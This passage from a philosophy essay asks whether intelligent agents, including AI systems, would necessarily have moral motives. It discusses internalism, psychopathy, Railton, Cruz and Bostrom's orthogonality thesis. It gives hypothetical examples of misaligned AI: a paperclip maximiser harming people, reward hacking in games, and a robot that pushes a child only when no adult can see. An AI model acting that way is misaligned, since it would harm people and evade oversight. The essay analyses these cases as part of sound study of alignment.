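David Hume had already denied that reason could do this. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he called reason "the slave of the passions". He thought we can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what we want, but that it can't make us want anything unless we already want something else. He wrote that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger would not be contrary to reason. If Hume is right, the woman can work out that breaking the stranger's arm will hurt him, but this will stop her only if she cares about his pain or about something else at stake, such as her self-respect.

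Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not. In one of his examples, a man too deep in grief to feel sympathy still helps someone because he sees that he ought to. Kant thought we should test whether an act is permissible by asking whether we could will that everyone act on the same principle. A woman who would hurt a stranger for enough money would have to will that everyone do the same, including strangers who might be paid to hurt her. But a being that had no body and needed nobody's help might have no trouble willing that.

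The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to close this gap in *Reason and Morality* (1978), which Armstrong mentions in *General purpose intelligence*. Gewirth argued that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Roughly, an agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose, so it must claim a right to them. Its only basis for this claim is that it is an agent, so to be consistent it must grant every other agent the same right.

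The argument's weak point is the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. The tiger needs to be free to hunt, and it can consistently accept that the man needs to be free to run away. It would contradict itself only if it had claimed that others *ought* not to interfere with it, but it can try to stop them without claiming that.

Most philosophers who write about motivation still seem to side with Hume, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006). On the modern version of his view, no belief moves anyone without a desire. One argument for this is that if beliefs alone could motivate, people with the same moral beliefs would have the same motives, and they don't seem to. Opponents such as John McDowell reply that someone who isn't moved has failed to understand something.

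Research on the brain hasn't settled the question. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, points out that many of Hume's opponents can accept that a desire precedes every normal action. The woman might first conclude that breaking the arm is wrong and, as a result, want not to do it. For May, the crucial question is whether the desire must always come before the moral belief. That would be hard to test in human adults, who had many desires long before they had any moral beliefs.

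### Judging without caring

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent makes a moral judgement if it says "killing people is wrong" whenever this is the correct answer, but has no inclination to avoid killing anyone. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it, and externalists deny this. The dispute is largely about the amoralist, someone who understands moral claims but is not moved by them.

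The simplest internalism, which allows no exceptions, has trouble with ordinary cases. A man with severe depression may still believe that he should visit his sick mother, yet feel no motivation to go. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) describes how internalists have qualified their view to allow for such people.

| View | Claim | What it implies about the unmoved agent |
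|---|---|---|
| Simple internalism | Anyone who judges an act wrong has some motive not to do it | It isn't really making a moral judgement |
| Conditional internalism, version 1 | This is true of anyone who is psychologically normal | It may be judging sincerely if it isn't psychologically normal |
| Conditional internalism, version 2 | This is true of anyone who is practically rational | It may be judging sincerely if it is irrational |
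| Deferred internalism | The motive can be missing if related judgements, such as the person's earlier ones or those of their community, came with motives | It may be judging sincerely if it used to care, or if its community does |
| Externalism | A moral judgement need not bring any motive | It may be judging sincerely |

The version about rationality gives the most support to the view that every reasoning agent would be moral. Michael Smith, who defends it, thinks that judging an act wrong means believing that one has a reason not to do it, so anyone unmoved by the judgement fails to act on her own beliefs about her reasons. But the tiger may not believe that it has any reason to spare the man. Bernard Williams argued that an agent has a reason to do something only if something it already cares about could move it to do it, and if he is right, the tiger isn't mistaken in lacking that belief.

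Internalism may also be only a claim about words. Eggers writes in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism* that Hume seems to have been making an observation about human psychology, whereas modern philosophers are usually making a point about the concept of a moral judgement. Björklund and colleagues explain the difference with an analogy from the philosopher Jon Tresan. Every planet orbits a star, but nothing in the nature of planets guarantees this. We just wouldn't call something a planet if it didn't. Likewise, we might refuse to call a belief a moral judgement unless some motivation went with it, but that wouldn't give the tiger any motivation.

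### Psychopathy and brain damage

Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite psychopaths as real amoralists. Psychopaths can often say which acts are wrong, but show little guilt or concern for the people they hurt. If they sincerely judge that these acts are wrong, simple internalism is false.

James Blair (1995) tested whether psychopaths understand moral wrongs as other people do. He asked patients in secure hospitals about moral offences, such as hitting someone, and about breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Even young children usually say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would not be. The psychopaths in Blair's study tended not to make this distinction, and they seldom mentioned the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. This suggested that they had learned a list of forbidden acts without understanding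 how the moral offences differed from the others.

However, they tended to treat both kinds of act as seriously wrong, as patients might if they hoped to be released. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) therefore told prisoners how many of the acts on a list most people would consider wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the prisoners to pick out those acts. The prisoners could then no longer make a good impression by calling everything wrong. Their overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although some components of the scores did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

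An internalist can accept this result, because a psychopath may know which acts *other people* consider wrong without judging them wrong himself. Similarly, an atheist who grew up among Catholics may be able to list the mortal sins without believing that anything is a sin. When Shaun Nichols asked people without philosophical training about psychopaths, most said that a psychopath can understand moral requirements without being motivated by them. Their answers are some evidence against simple internalism as an account of what people ordinarily mean, but they aren't evidence about what goes on in a psychopath's mind.

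Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region behind the eyes, may provide a clearer case. Adina Roskies (2003) argued that people who suffered this damage as adults can still pass tests of moral reasoning but don't seem motivated by their conclusions. Michael Cholbi, and separately Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, replied with evidence that these patients may not have ordinary moral beliefs and may not have lost all their moral motivation. Even if Roskies is right, the patients are a problem only for some kinds of internalism. They presumably cared about right and wrong before their injuries, and deferred internalism allows for that exception.

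Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were two. Their basic intellectual abilities were normal, but they behaved very badly towards other people and, unlike patients injured as adults, also did poorly on tests of moral reasoning. The study was very small, so it is weak evidence on its own. But if the pattern is real, people need this part of the brain to learn morality, and may be able to keep some moral knowledge if it is damaged later.

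This evidence suggests that someone can reason fairly well and have very little moral motivation. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether internalism is true, since a psychopath who doesn't sincerely judge that breaking an arm is wrong is at least as dangerous as one who does. But the evidence can't show that only the feelings are missing, because these people often have other problems. Anderson's patients, for example, were also bad at considering what would happen to them later.

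### Whether learning brings morality with it

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, cites research in which psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to imagine bad outcomes, including outcomes for themselves. He thinks these deficits are connected to psychopaths' moral deficits. He suggests that learning about the world and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. If they do, removing the second ability from an intelligent agent would damage its general intelligence.

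His argument begins with trust. A baby can check that her eyes are reliable only by using her senses, so she has to trust them first and correct them later. She also has to rely on somebody before she can find out whom to believe. She must learn to predict the people around her too, which she can't do well if she assumes they all want what she wants. She therefore comes to represent other people's goals separately from her own, which moral judgement also requires. By three or four, children in several cultures will resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

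Railton finds similar signs in adults. He asked his students about a case in which you can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people only by beckoning a man onto the track, where he will die. Usually, 60% to 70% said you shouldn't. In another case, you can wave the five off the track, but another man will see you wave and step into the trolley's path. Between 70% and 90% said you should wave. Most students would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton infers that people judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it, using the same abilities they use to predict behaviour in general. He admits that these classroom polls are only suggestive.

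If he is right, any agent that understood people well could probably learn what they think is wrong. But it might not be motivated to avoid doing those things, just as a confidence trickster knows what makes people trust someone and uses that knowledge to rob them.

Railton accepts that some manipulative people are intelligent and successful over long periods, but he replies that they exploit a community they couldn't have built. No known human society consists mostly of people who cooperate only when it benefits them, and he thinks the communities that solve problems best depart furthest from that strategy. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each withheld its data to gain an advantage.

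This is a good reason for an agent to cooperate while it needs other agents. The reason holds only while wb > c, the condition for repeated cooperation given earlier. That is, the chance of meeting again (w) must be greater than the cost of helping (c) divided by the value of the partner's help (b).

| Value of the partner's help (b) | Chance of meeting again needed for cooperation to pay |
|---|---|
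| 5 | More than 20% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 1.1 | More than 91% |
| 0.9 | Cooperation never pays |

An agent that became much more capable than its partners might gain less and less from their help. If it had cooperated only for the benefits, it would stop. Railton thinks that humans would be more valuable to superintelligent machines as partners than as "peons or fodder", but this prediction about the value of human help could turn out to be false. His view gives every agent a moral *motive* only if the agent comes to care about cooperating for its own sake. This often seems to happen in children, but they are helpless for years and may have innate social drives, so it may not happen in other kinds of agents.

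In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Cruz (2019) argues that having a body and living in our world would be enough to give an agent the foundations of human morality. Resources are finite, so the agent would have to deal with others who want the same things. It could achieve much more with their help than alone, and it would depend on tools, writing and customs it shared with them. Cruz claims that such an agent's values would differ from ours no more than people's values differ from one another's, not that it would behave well. He excludes machines built for one special purpose.

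Having to deal with others needn't make an agent moral, though. Cruz himself lists fighting and deception among the ways to settle a conflict over resources. The intelligent tiger has a body and competes for food, but it could treat people as rivals or prey. His best example, the dog, also suggests that something more is necessary. He ranks dogs second only to humans in open-ended intelligence because they are so responsive to our emotions and customs. Wolves also have bodies and live in groups, but few people would trust one alone with a baby. Cruz acknowledges that dogs became so responsive to us partly through massive selective breeding.

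Cruz replies that an intelligence too different from ours would not seem like intelligence to us. We might call it something else, but the name would hardly matter if it could outwit us.

### Intelligence and final goals

The opposite view, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. In Bostrom's example, an AI far more intelligent than any human wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, so it turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

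People sometimes appeal to the behaviour of scientists, but it is not good evidence about whether intelligence makes anyone more moral. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they needed no special moral insight to oppose Hitler. Armstrong lists several scientists who did terrible things or supported those who did, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, a committed Nazi. All of these scientists were human, so we can't learn from them how agents without human drives would behave.

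Dung's main reply to Railton, in the paper of the same title (2024), is that a superintelligence might be excellent at moral reasoning and still not care about its conclusions. If its goal were to make paperclips, it could write the best ethics papers in the world and still pursue that goal. It might also be able to reconsider the goal but have no motive to change it, because a version of itself that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, which would make his team less likely to win.

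But people do sometimes change their deepest aims. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives to eat and breathe, which nobody reasons their way out of. That makes his claim about humans easier to defend but less interesting, because most of what people live for, including their moral commitments, would no longer count as a final goal. He also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect, which seems a safer answer.

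Dung also considers an argument from metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. If there are objective moral truths that a superintelligence would discover, and internalism is true, then the superintelligence would apparently have to be motivated to do what is right. In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, compared with 45% for externalism.

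Dung grants the strongest form of internalism and still rejects the conclusion. Even if that form is true, a superintelligence could say "killing is wrong" and then kill everyone. Internalism implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung reasonably calls "not comforting".

Dung also offers a positive argument from reinforcement learning. Programmers can use much the same methods to train an AI system on many different reward functions. Some systems have learned to exploit flaws in a video game's scoring, for example by going round in circles collecting points, with great skill and no apparent purpose. This suggests that skill doesn't depend on a sensible goal. But as Turner argued, a learner doesn't necessarily come to want whatever its reward function measures, so programmers who can choose the reward can't necessarily choose the goal. Dung leaves open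 whether programmers could train a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems with just any reward function. Railton's theory gives some reason to doubt that they could, though nobody has shown that they couldn't.

Armstrong defends a slightly weaker version of the orthogonality thesis, which excludes goals too complicated for an agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid. He argues that if all superintelligent systems converged on the same morality, someone trying to build a system with an immoral goal would fail even if they knew about the convergence and took every precaution against it. He thinks this is very unlikely.

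He also imagines an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions. A person with any goal could ask it what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that served her goal best. Together, she and the Oracle would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies this is possible has to explain why accurate predictions would be available only to agents with good intentions.

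These are strong arguments that a very capable agent *could* lack moral motives. They are weaker evidence about which agents are likely to exist, and Cruz accepts that such an agent is possible. They also don't directly refute Kant, because Armstrong sets aside the debate about moral realism and defines intelligence as efficiency. A Kantian could say that an efficient paperclip maximiser isn't fully rational, but then the claim that every rational agent has moral motives would no longer cover everything that can plan, predict and argue.

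The disagreement also matters in practice. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett think many people tacitly assume that more capable AI systems will be safer and more moral. They appeal to the orthogonality thesis to argue that greater intelligence alone can't make such systems less dangerous.

### What other learners would need

The argument at the start of this section assumes that human moral motives depend on evolved drives. If people mostly learn their moral values, other good learners could acquire them too, but only if they found the right things rewarding and had the right experiences.

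Suppose a family brings up two robots, Ada and Bo, alongside their daughter. Both learn from reward, and both become very good at predicting when the girl will cry. Ada's reward function counts the girl's crying as bad, while Bo's depends only on how full its battery is. When the girl stands between them and the charger, Ada learns to go round her, but Bo learns to push past her unless an adult is nearby, because adults switch it off when they catch it pushing. The robots had the same upbringing and understand the girl equally well, but only Ada has learned to avoid hurting her for the girl's sake.

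Bo might still decide early on never to push, and never test that rule again, as some people may do with learned prohibitions. It would then be reliably averse to pushing but have no concern for the girl, and the aversion might not extend to other ways of hurting her.

Byrnes draws a similar conclusion about AI systems. Humans share most of their innate reward function, so we easily overlook how much a child's moral development depends on it. Other agents needn't share it, and raising one in a loving family would not make up for the difference. Railton partly concedes this in his own proposal, because he would equip artificial systems with curiosity and a default willingness to trust and cooperate before they learn about ethics.

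The right reward function wouldn't be enough either. The Ilongot boys who had to take a stranger's head presumably had ordinary human social drives, but they grew up in a community that honoured the killing. If Ada's family taught it that the neighbours' children were enemies, it might learn to respond very differently to their crying.

Whether every reasoning agent would have moral motives depends less than it first appears on whether moral values are innate or learned. An agent may lack innate values if its nature differs from ours, or learned ones if its upbringing does. The necessary drives also don't have to come from human evolution. Another social species might evolve similar ones, and a programmer might be able to write them into a reward function.

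### Whether moral beliefs are true

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street raised a different question that is easy to confuse with this one. She asks whether evolved moral beliefs could be true in the way moral realists think, meaning true regardless of how anybody feels about them.

Evolution has strongly influenced what people value, and Street argues that realists have no good account of how this influence is related to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, our values could be right only by an astonishing coincidence. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. But a simpler explanation of why people think they should look after their children is that parents who did so had more children who survived,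 whether or not the belief was true. Street concludes that moral truths, if there are any, depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements.

Realists have several replies, but the dispute is about truth and justification, not about what motivates an agent. Even if it is objectively wrong for the intelligent tiger to eat people, the tiger might know this and eat them anyway. And every intelligent species might happen to evolve in groups and dislike seeing others in pain, even if there are no objective moral truths.

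The two questions would be connected if knowing a moral truth were enough to make anyone act on it. J. L. Mackie thought that objective values would have to motivate anyone who knew them, as he believed they did in Plato's theory, and he found such values so strange that he denied they exist. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists can reject Mackie's description and hold that someone might recognise a moral fact without being moved by it, because of her other motives or the way her mind works.
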